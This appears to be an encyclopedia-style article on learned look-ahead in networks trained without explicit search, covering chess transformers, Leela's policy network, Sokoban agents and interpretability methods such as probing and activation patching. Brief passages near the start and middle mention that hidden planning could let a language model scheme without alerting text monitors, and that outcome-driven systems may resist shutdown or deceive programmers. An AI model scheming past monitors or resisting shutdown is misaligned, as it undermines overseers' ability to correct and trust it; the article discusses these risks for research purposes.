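# Learned look-ahead in neural networks trained without explicit search

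## What it means for a network to look ahead without a search program

Some neural networks learn to look ahead during training, although nobody built a search procedure into them. Their activations, the numbers they compute between input and output, represent steps several moves or words in the future, and these representations influence the step they output now. Researchers have looked for this learned look-ahead in networks that play chess, in agents that solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and in language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

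Learned look-ahead is a topic in both computer science, where planning has usually meant a purpose-built algorithm, and AI safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a language model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting whoever monitors its text. Researchers disagree about how common such planning is, and much of the disagreement arises because different papers use "planning" for quite different findings.

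### How a search program looks ahead

A classical chess engine tries each legal move on an internal copy of the board, tries each of the opponent's replies, scores the positions it reaches, and carries the scores back to the present. (A move means one turn by one player, which chess players call a half-move or ply.)

Suppose White can choose between a capture and a quiet move, and Black has two replies to each. Scores are in pawns from White's point of view, so White wants high scores and Black wants low ones.

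| White's move | Score right after the move | Score after Black's reply 1 | Score after Black's reply 2 | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | +4 | +5 | −3 | −3 |
| Quiet move | +1.5 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

A player who judged each move only by the position right after it would capture, since +4 beats +1.5. The engine assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so the capture is worth min(+5, −3) = −3 and the quiet move is worth min(+1, +2) = +1. The engine takes the larger value, max(−3, +1) = +1, and plays the quiet move. Chess programmers call the best line for both sides the principal variation, which here is the quiet move followed by the reply that leads to +1.

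Explicit search is done by a program outside the network that tries out sequences of future moves and compares where they lead. The number of positions grows quickly with depth. A chess position offers roughly thirty legal moves, so looking two moves ahead means scoring about 900 positions, and looking four ahead means scoring about 810,000. Practical engines therefore skip most of the tree of possible moves. Monte Carlo tree search, the method in DeepMind's AlphaZero, extends the tree mainly along promising lines and uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the value of the positions where it stops. The searched part of the tree is stored in the computer's memory, and a programmer can print it out, including the rejected lines.

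### How a policy network chooses a move

A policy network takes a situation as input and outputs a probability for each available action. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, normally pairs such a network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network assigns a list of 768 numbers to each of the 64 squares and passes the lists through fifteen layers of arithmetic. It then computes a score for every pair of departure and arrival squares, discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. It uses the same number of layers for every position, and no program makes a move on a board and looks at the result.

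In the example above, the network might give the quiet move 80% and the capture 20%. It could do this because it learned a rule of thumb in training that captures of this shape tend to go wrong, or because some of its fifteen layers computed Black's strong reply and later layers used the result. The network chooses the same move either way, so much of the evidence for look-ahead has to come from inside the network.

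A value network, which estimates how well a situation will turn out, can also pick moves. The chess transformers that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) mostly estimate a win percentage for each legal move in the current position, and a few lines of code select the move with the highest. This takes one estimate per legal move, but nothing outside the network constructs a future position. *Amortized Planning* also tests a version that is, strictly speaking, a search one move deep. It applies the rules of chess to generate every position one move ahead, then picks the one the network rates worst for the opponent.

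"Amortized planning" means doing the work of planning during training, so that the trained network can give a planner's answer directly. Direct optimization instead compares options against an objective afresh for each new case. Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* takes both terms from statistics, where "amortized" is used much as it is in bookkeeping, because the work of collecting solved examples and learning from them is spread over every later use. Tree search is a standard direct method. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a hybrid, since its search relies on learned guesses. The term "amortized" doesn't specify what the network has learned. It may have learned a huge stock of patterns, or a procedure that itself searches for options that score well on some objective. In the second case, the network is a learned optimizer (also called a mesa-optimizer).

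### Three senses of "without explicit search"

In papers about networks that play or plan, "without search" can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that no search program runs when the network is in use. A stronger claim is that no search program runs during training to produce results for the network to learn from. The strongest is that no search program helped produce the training examples, even before training began.

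| System | Search in use | Search inside the training loop | Search behind the training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, complete | Yes | Yes | Yes, its own |
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | No | Yes | Yes, AlphaZero's own |
| Leela's policy network, as Jenner and colleagues studied it | No | No | Yes, by an earlier model |
| Chess transformers of Ruoss and colleagues | No | No | Yes, by the engine Stockfish 16 |
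| Sokoban agent | No | No | No; it learns from reward |
| Language models in their first training stage | No | No | Almost none; mostly text that people wrote |

Ruoss and colleagues list Leela under reinforcement learning, next to AlphaZero, but Jenner and colleagues report in their appendix that the version they examined was trained by supervised learning, on games that an earlier model had produced with Monte Carlo tree search. The two chess systems in this literature were therefore both trained to reproduce the results of a search. Look-ahead inside such a network would show that a network can learn the skill from the output of a search, but not that the skill arises without one.

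*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a clearer case of training without search. Its Sokoban agent learned from rewards through model-free reinforcement learning, without examples of good play, a model of the environment or a search procedure. The agent's network makes three passes through its layers before each move, but no code makes it use the extra passes to consider future moves.

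Language models are first trained to predict the next token of existing text. No search program supplies the answers, but much of the text comes from people who knew where their sentence or proof was going, so it carries traces of human planning. Developers later train the models further, often with rewards. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read a plan written there. Studies of internal look-ahead examine what a model represents about upcoming words before it writes them.

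### A ladder of claims

Statements about internal planning range from modest to very strong. Five of them, in rising order:

1. *Decoding.* Researchers can read a future step from the network's activations.
2. *Causal use.* Changing the representation of the future step changes what the network outputs now.
3. *Fitted steps.* The network chooses the steps in between so that the future step will work when it comes.
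4. *Comparison.* The network represents several lines of action, and its choice depends on how they compare.
5. *Goal scoring.* The network rates where the lines lead by how well the outcomes serve a goal, and the ratings settle the choice.

We can say a network looks ahead internally when its representation of a possible future causally affects its output, and that it searches internally when it compares possible futures. The criteria are ordered by how much a researcher has to show, but they do not form a strict chain of implication. For example, a network could rate a single line of moves against a goal and reject it if the rating is poor, without comparing it with another line.

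An example from Hanna and Ameisen shows why decoding is the weakest evidence of look-ahead. A model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no plan to continue the series, yet a classifier could easily use its activations at "4" to predict the number three places ahead.

The same paper splits planning in language models into two conditions. Forward planning means that a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. Backward planning means that the representation also causes the model to write a context in which the word fits. Take the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin." If a model already represents Austin when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation stops it from writing "Austin" two words later, the model is planning forward. But it would have written "is" anyway, so the representation did not affect the word in between. On the ladder, forward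 planning alone ranks above decoding and below causal use as defined above, because the representation may affect only the later word. Backward planning reaches the level of fitted steps.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn much the same idea into a pass-or-fail test. They look for an internal component that points towards a word the model has not yet written, then suppress it and let the model continue. If the next word changes, at least one other word on the way to the target changes too, and the target word disappears, they count the model as planning. If suppression matters only just before the target, they call it improvisation. The test has strict criteria for when the component must matter, but it does not require that the changed words in the middle were originally chosen to lead to the target.

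In chess, the middle levels are nearly the same. The opponent makes every other move, and a policy network treats each position as a new problem, so the only move it can choose to suit a later one is the move it is about to play.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) calls a model forward-looking if it prepares for later steps, and branch-aware if it keeps several possible continuations open before committing to one. Bush and colleagues use a more demanding definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Two studies of the same network can therefore both be right when one finds no planning by this definition and the other finds plenty by decoding.

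Consequentialist cognition means choosing actions whose predicted outcomes serve a goal. A chess engine that searches a game tree does this within chess, while a person who plays chess for prize money to rent a car does it across several parts of life.

A designer might want to avoid look-ahead because, in a system that chooses actions by their outcomes, actions that prevent it from being switched off score well whenever being switched off would prevent the outcome, whether or not anyone intended that. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, traces strategies such as resisting shutdown and deceiving programmers to this way of choosing actions, combined with enough understanding of the situation. It adds that blocking one harmful strategy often leaves a similar one available. These concerns have led to proposals for systems that only answer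 questions, imitate a person, or take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly (approval-directed designs). All of these systems might still plan internally. The entry raises this possibility about imitation, since a system that copies a human planner well must represent planning somewhere inside itself.

### What researchers can do to a network, and what it proves

Most of the networks in question are transformers. A transformer divides its input into positions, which are tokens in a language model and board squares in Leela, and keeps a running list of numbers for each. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the collection of these lists, the residual stream, as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention heads carry information from one position to another, with a weight for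 every pair of positions that sets how much flows. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the information at each position separately. In symbols, with h for the residual stream:

h after the layer = h before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Because the network adds the outputs of its parts together, a researcher can delete the contribution of one head at one position or replace it with another. In Leela, any square can use information from any other, whereas in most language models information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones.

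The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products for every possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. A probe that is too powerful can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. To guard against this, researchers train the same kind of probe on data that cannot contain anything the network learned. Jenner and colleagues use activations from a copy of the network with random weights, and Bush and colleagues use the picture of the puzzle alone. If the probe is much more accurate on the trained network's activations, that means the network computed the answer.

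A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this weakness to the separation between the probe and the network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image networks that count objects. Probes could decode the count accurately from certain positions in the last layer, but replacing the activations there did not affect the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations changed the answer at positions where probes had found little, so a failed probe does not rule out causal use either.

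Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses a piece of information, by replacing one internal activation with its value from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation overwritten by the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. What the prompts share, such as the language and the type of question, stays constant. Repeating this for each layer and position maps where the difference matters. Chess studies do the same with two positions that differ by a single detail. They often report the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where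 p is the probability of the correct move. A drop of 1 lowers a probability of 50% to about 27%, and a drop of 2 lowers it to about 12%.

Patching activations from an altered input into a normal run shows which components are necessary, while patching normal activations into an altered run shows which are sufficient. If a result depends on two components together, restoring only one has no effect, and the experimenter may wrongly dismiss that component. If either component is enough, damaging only one has no effect. Real networks do contain such backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect when researchers disabled the usual one. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that patching missed some components and exaggerated others in a well-studied circuit of the language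 model GPT-2, because their effect depended on the state of the rest. A null result from patching is therefore weaker evidence than a positive one.

Ablation sets a component to zero, or sometimes to its average value, to measure how much worse the network performs without it. It is blunter than patching, since it removes everything the component carried and can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation. Experimenters can make it more precise by ablating a smaller target, such as the single attention weight through which one square influences another, instead of a whole head.

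Steering adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the activations to change what the network does. It is the natural test for fitted steps, since researchers can steer a language model towards a different final word and check whether the words before it change to suit. Good directions can be hard to find, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, note cases where a probe detects a property accurately but steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour. Successful steering shows that the representation can control the output under the tested conditions. Patching or ablating the network's natural activity is a better test of whether it ordinarily reaches its output by that route.

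Studies of language models usually apply these interventions to features instead of single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder uses similar features to approximate an MLP's output from its input. Researchers name a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely, but the name is an informed guess until an intervention supports it. They then trace which features influence which others and call the resulting diagram a circuit.

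None of these methods can show comparison or goal scoring by itself. To show comparison in the example of the capture and the quiet move, an experimenter would have to find the network's representation of the capture line, which it does not play, including the reply that refutes it, and then check that erasing the refutation makes the capture more likely. To show goal scoring, the experimenter would also have to leave both lines in place, change only the network's estimate of how good their endings are, and check that its choice follows the changed estimate. Jenner and colleagues say they tested a single line of play and not whether Leela compares several. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do look for alternatives by measuring how much a model's internal states reveal about correct answers it did not give, but this is a form of decoding and shows only a statistical association.

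## How well networks play chess when search is taken away

Playing strength is the easiest evidence of learned look-ahead to collect. Good chess seems to require looking ahead, so a network that plays well without a search program may be doing some look-ahead itself. Ruoss and colleagues tested this idea at large scale in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*.

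### Training on Stockfish's scores

The team took 10 million human games from Lichess, a free chess site, and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million. The engine Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion action-values, which are estimates of how well a player will do after making a particular move. The work would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The team published the resulting dataset as ChessBench.

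Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a formula from Lichess converts them to a win percentage:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn converts to 59%, and an advantage of four pawns to 81%. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it gives the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. The team recorded every forced mate as 100%, regardless of its length, which caused problems later.

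The networks are transformers with up to 270 million parameters. They treat the prediction as a choice among 128 equal bins between 0% and 100%, and output a probability for each bin. The training target is a narrow bell curve over the bins, centred on Stockfish's value, so a near miss costs less than a wild one. If q(z) is the target's weight on bin z, and P(z) is the network's probability for it, the loss for one position and one move is

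loss = −Σ q(z) log P(z)

The average of the bins, weighted by these probabilities, is the move's predicted value, and the program plays the legal move with the highest. For example, a network that puts 70% on a bin near 60 and 30% on a bin near 40 values the move at 54%. (This is close to the rule for an approval-directed agent, with Stockfish in the overseer's place.)

### Results with and without search

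Chess ratings are measured in Elo points, and only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. A player rated d Elo points above the opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. This average is 0.64 for a lead of 100 Elo points and 0.91 for a lead of 400.

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament with 400 games per pairing. They also tested the players on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the player got every move right.

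| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network | One move deep | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Transformer, 270M parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
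| Transformer, 9M parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| AlphaZero, value network | One move deep | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | No | 1777 | 56.1% |

The largest transformer is 412 Elo points weaker than its teacher, which means it should score about 9% in a match between them. The transformer solves almost exactly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with tree search, but is 171 points weaker over whole games. Tree search adds 566 points to the strength of Leela's policy network and 693 to AlphaZero's. A single pass through these networks therefore doesn't match the playing strength of a search that uses a few hundred more passes.

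Value networks beat policy networks in both families. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) treats choosing moves by value as a depth-one search and takes the advantage as a sign that look-ahead still matters. An experiment by Ruoss and colleagues suggests that the advantage comes from the training labels instead. They trained three small networks on 40 million examples each: one to predict the value of a move, one to predict the value of a position, and one to predict which move Stockfish ranked best. Only the position-value network is given the board after each candidate move, yet it scored about the same as the move-value network. They finished 264 and 252 points, respectively, above the network that copied Stockfish's choice. That network's labels left out how good the other moves were, which may be why it did worse.

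This explanation fits Leela less well. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela's policy network learns from how often a tree search visited each move, so its labels contain information about the alternatives. It still trails the value network by 126 points, so seeing the next position probably does help in Leela's case.

The Leela rows also need a correction. Ruoss and colleagues call the network they used, T82, convolutional, which would mean each layer combines information only from nearby squares. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* identifies it as a transformer, and its full name, T82-768x15x24h, stands for 768 numbers per square, 15 layers and 24 attention heads. The mistake may come from the project's download page, Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks*, which lists sizes under "Filters" and "Blocks" even for transformers. The correction makes the 2292 rating more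 useful, because it belongs to the network in which Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves.

### Why people lose to it and programs don't

The 270M transformer reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895, a grandmaster's rating in that pool, in 174 games against people. Blitz games give each player a few minutes in total. In 228 games played almost entirely against other programs, its rating was only 2299.

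Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for why the network's rating is lower against programs than against people. People resign hopeless positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to spoil a win. People and programs also rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Finally, the network sometimes makes tactical blunders, which programs punish more reliably than people do.

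The observations of strong players recruited to study the games give some support to the last explanation. They described the network's style as aggressive, with many sacrifices that are hard for a person to answer in a few minutes, and found that most of its losses to programs were each caused by one tactical blunder. In one game, the network captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop, and White trapped and won the bishop by advancing a pawn to g4. Even a shallow search would have caught this. If such blunders explain most of the gap, the rating against programs better reflects how far the network can look ahead.

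Blitz also favours the network because it would choose the same move if it had an hour, while a person would play much better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives about 500 Elo as the usual estimate of the difference in quality between blitz and classical play. Partly for this reason, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" and speak of master strength. They note that nobody has tested these networks against people at classical time controls. Apart from online blitz, the only result against a person they know of is a 5–0 score against a player rated above 2100, which Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report for a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*.

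### More layers, and two ways to spoil a win

If a network works through a line of play one step per layer, extra layers should let it look further ahead. Ruoss and colleagues tested this by comparing small networks with the same number of parameters but different depths.

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 54.7% | 40.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

They conclude that depth helps up to about 16 layers. The numbers are too rough to say much more. This test used 1,000 puzzles, so chance alone can move a score near 80% by about 2.5 points in either direction, and the results for 8, 16 and 32 layers are not clearly different. The drop from two layers to four is much too big to be luck with the puzzles, and no theory of look-ahead predicts it, so training runs probably vary a lot. A deeper network can also recognise more complicated patterns, which would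 raise the score without any look-ahead. (How far a given number of layers could look ahead in principle is a separate, theoretical question.)

The networks also have trouble finishing games. Every forced mate has the label 100%, so the networks learn to rate a mate in three and a mate in five equally. In one game, the 9M network had a mate in three but began a mate in five instead. This would be harmless if it completed the mate, but it chooses each move afresh, so it can keep switching between winning lines until it draws or blunders. This failure comes from the labels, which leave out the distance to mate, so it is little evidence of whether the network can look ahead.

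The headline rating depends partly on the team's remedy, which uses the search engine Stockfish, but only in positions the network has already won. When the network's top five moves all score above 99%, the program checks whether Stockfish also scores them that high. If it does, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates best.

The other weakness is that the network can't detect repeated positions, because its input describes only the current one. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, so the program assigns a value of 50% to any move that would make a position occur for the third time. An opponent can still steer the game towards a repetition several moves in advance, and look-ahead inside the network couldn't prevent this without the earlier positions as input.

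### Stronger policy networks, 2024 to 2026

The Leela project has since surpassed DeepMind's result with networks that choose a move in a single pass. Most of the gain came from letting information travel across the board more easily. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that in a convolutional network, information about h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1, the opposite corner. A transformer can pass it along in one step, and the project added a component that adjusts attention to how chess pieces move. The resulting network, BT4, was 270 Elo stronger on policy alone than the project's best convolutional network, with slightly fewer parameters.

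Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, named this family of designs the Chessformer. Their 240M-parameter version scored 2347 by policy and 2385 by value. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then ran a new tournament, which included a 191M-parameter model:

| Network | Choosing by policy | Choosing by value |
|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, 191M | 2374 | 2466 |
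| DeepMind transformer, 270M | not tested | 2299 |
| Leela convolutional network, 195M | 2096 | 2168 |

The Chessformer's policy needs about one fifty-sixth of the computation that DeepMind's model uses per move, mainly because it runs once instead of once for every legal move. Only the differences between ratings in the table mean much, because Monroe and colleagues fixed the scale by setting DeepMind's model to 2299, a rating from its 228 games on Lichess. Search still helps these networks. The complete Leela engine gained more than 100 Elo when a Chessformer replaced its convolutional network.

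Miłosz and colleagues tested whether training a policy network to imitate a search holds it back when it plays without one. It might, because the training examples come from a player that will search again on the next turn and that reaches positions a weaker player wouldn't. They fine-tuned the 2374-rated Chessformer on games against itself, without any search. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained about 17 Elo, with a margin of error of 8. Longer training may add more, but the mismatch doesn't seem to make the network much weaker.

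As a control, Monroe and colleagues trained a version only on puzzles. Its score on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it lost 258 Elo in actual play. A high puzzle score evidently doesn't make a strong player, though puzzles are an appealing measure of look-ahead because they test forcing tactics, the part of chess where calculation matters most. The researchers add that the standard puzzle set is close to saturated.

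### Unfamiliar boards and altered games

A network that has only learned common configurations should do badly when the configurations change. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár trained a 270M-parameter network to copy Stockfish's preferred moves (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025). They excluded from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

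The network solved 54.7% of puzzles of the excluded kind and 58.8% of ordinary ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, the difference could be chance. Its moves were also nearly always legal, although nothing forced them to be. Its only illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces, which may not move because they shield their own king from capture. It made that mistake in 4 of 342 positions with a pin. A player respects a pin by considering what the opponent could capture next, but a network could instead learn to recognize pins as a visual pattern.

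The network did worse in positions with many reasonable moves. On ordinary, non-puzzle boards with extra pieces, its move matched Stockfish's first choice about 30% of the time, compared with 56% on familiar boards. On artificial boards with up to four rooks and fifteen knights for White, the match rate fell to 2%. That figure probably overstates the failure, since White may have dozens of winning moves in such a position and the test counts only one as correct. However, the network also chose illegal moves on about 10% of these boards.

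Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, so memorised openings are of little use. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network of Mészáros and colleagues came third of six players at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. Against the mostly casual players on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that people rely on familiar openings as much as the network does, so the change hurts both equally, while Stockfish can still search. The 9M network of Ruoss and colleagues had a larger drop against programs, from 2054 to 1539. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network of Mészáros and colleagues came last, although it won 76 of its 250 games as Black.

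These networks learn the rules in a fairly general form, and their tactics carry over to some new situations, but much of their strategy depends on familiar structures. This is weaker evidence against internal look-ahead than it may seem, because a network could have learned to look ahead using parts that work only on familiar boards. The network of Mészáros and colleagues also plays at the level of an average online player, so a Chessformer might not fail in the same places.

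### Look-ahead or very good pattern recognition

The results rule out play from memorised positions, because only 1.33% of the starting positions in the puzzle set of Ruoss and colleagues also occur in the training data, and nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. A network that relied on rules of thumb could produce similar outputs, so the results don't establish Ruoss and colleagues' suggestion that the network contains an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based algorithm.

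In some positions, pattern recognition beats search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, apparently lost, built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own side as about seven pawns ahead, and its evaluation stayed far too high for more than a hundred moves. The 240M Chessformer, in one pass, gave the only move that holds the draw a probability of 92.8% and a draw a probability of 76%. It can hardly have calculated a hundred moves ahead, so it must have recognised something about the structure. If recognition can find such a move, strong play elsewhere is weak evidence of look-ahead.

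The paper's example of long-term planning has a similar problem. In a famous game, the English grandmaster Nigel Short marched his king up the board into the enemy position, and the network picks the right king move at each of the four steps. But it received each position separately, so it may have chosen the first step because of where the king was going, or it may just have found a good move in each position without planning the march.

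Accuracy on forced mates looks more promising as a measure, because the length of the calculation is known. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer's policy on mates of different lengths, counting the winning side's turns:

| Length of forced mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

(Lin and colleagues found 71% for mates in five with the same network, using a different selection of puzzles.) Part of the decline is accumulated error, since a mate in five requires five correct moves. But the first move also seems harder for the network to find in longer mates. If the rest of the puzzle after a correct first move is about as hard as an average mate one turn shorter, dividing each figure by the one before it gives the success rate on the first move alone. That rate is 99% for mates in two, 83% for mates in four and 75% for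 mates in five.

A network with limited look-ahead would behave this way, but a network that recognises mating patterns would too, because long mates are more varied and each one is rarer in the training data.

One game also suggests that look-ahead, if it happens, is unreliable. In one position, the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues strongly favoured giving up a rook on b4 and rated Black as better, while Stockfish preferred White. After White captured the rook, the network's evaluation on its next turn agreed with Stockfish's. If the network had accurately evaluated the position two moves ahead, its evaluation would have agreed with Stockfish's before it gave up the rook.

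## Future moves inside the policy network of Leela Chess Zero

If a network picks a move because of the moves that would follow, its activations should contain information about those later moves, and corrupting that information should change its pick. Jenner and colleagues looked for such information in Leela's policy network, and they explain their experiments with one puzzle. White plays a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

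On its own, the knight move gives away a piece for nothing. It works only because of the rook move that follows. Leela receives the starting position and must output the knight move after a single forward pass. It receives the position after Black's capture later, as a new input, so in principle it might not compute the rook move until then. The experiments test whether the rook move already influences the first pass.

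### Where the network could keep a future move

Leela has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. Its score for a move depends only on the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network treats future moves in much the same way, storing information about them at the squares they involve. Each layer outputs 49,152 activations, any of which might contain information about a future rook move to h4, but if they are right, the search can focus on the activations at h4.

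The network's design also helps it work out moves. The input for each square lists the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn the geometry of the board from scratch. It has 360 attention heads and rather small MLPs, so an unusually large share of its capacity is used to pass information between squares.

The original network also takes earlier positions of the game as input. The experiments need altered boards, and inventing a believable history for each would have been difficult, so the team fine-tuned Leela until it gave the same output with or without the history. The fine-tuning did not reduce its playing strength.

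### Puzzles that a small network gets wrong

Leela may not need to look ahead in an easy position, so the team chose positions that a rule of thumb was unlikely to solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a principal variation of at least three moves. They ran a much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters, on these puzzles and discarded those where it gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela to give each of the solver's moves at least 50%, and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained.

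Keeping only solved puzzles may look like picking the successes. Jenner and colleagues did it for a practical reason: their methods check for one specific line, and a puzzle has one correct continuation but many wrong ones. If Leela fails a puzzle, it may still have looked ahead along some wrong line, and nobody would know which line to test for. (Later work did find the same signs of look-ahead in many puzzles that Leela gets wrong.)

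The preference for hard puzzles is a bigger limitation, because it means the results can't show how often look-ahead matters in an ordinary game. The team doesn't claim that Leela uses it in every position. In *38.3*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Jenner told Filan (2024) that his best guess was that Leela always does some look-ahead, but that it often makes no difference because simpler rules are enough to choose the move.

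The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6. Most of the effects below are weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles, and one reverses.

Activation patching needs an altered copy of every board. If the two versions differ a lot, almost any square will matter, and the result will have little to do with look-ahead. So a program generated a few hundred small changes to each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept a change only if Leela's probability for the right move fell below 10% while the small network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. It also threw out changes that made the position much better for the solver, since these often just create a more tempting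 move, such as winning a queen. Of the remaining changes, it picked the one that affected the small network's output least.

In the example, the altered square is h6, on the file along which the rook gives mate. A pawn there would block the check and make the combination fail, but a player who looked only at the knight move would see little difference.

### Damaging the square of the third move

The team took Leela's activations for the altered board and copied them into its run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers only h6 matters much, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers the most important square is g6, where the network computes the score of the knight move. Any network with this design would show both effects. In the layers between, around layer 10, the most important square in the example is h4, where the rook will land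 two moves later.

Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of 61 other squares lowers the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. These 61 exclude the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. The comparison favors them, because the most influential one is chosen separately for each puzzle.

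Being a good attacking square in general probably doesn't explain why h4 matters, because the 61 other squares include plenty of those, and the strongest of them in each puzzle has less than a third of the effect. The squares that pieces leave, such as d4, also have little effect. Jenner and colleagues don't know why the network favours landing squares.

The effects behind these averages vary a lot between puzzles. In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that some puzzles show no effect, even after all the filtering. The team looked at some of these by hand and could usually find an excuse, but he granted that this might not persuade a reader. When an intervention works, it often lowers the probability of the correct move from 50% or 60% to about 10%.

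Jenner and colleagues repeated the experiments using Leela's estimated chance of winning in place of the move probability and got very similar results. This is expected because the two outputs share almost the whole network. The third move's square therefore affects Leela's evaluation of the position as well as its choice of move.

### An attention head that links the third move to the first

If the network chooses the knight move because of the rook move, information has to get from h4 to g6 before the network scores the knight move. Attention heads carry information between squares, so the team patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

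Each attention head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 is the one that lets the first move's landing square receive information from the third move's. By chance, this would happen in about one puzzle in 4,000. The network uses about 1.5 million attention weights on each position, yet setting just this one to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

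Jenner and colleagues describe this as information moving "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. The phrase is figurative, since neither move has happened yet and the information crosses the board in one step. This movement of information also fits the patching results well, because the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square becomes more important after layer 12.

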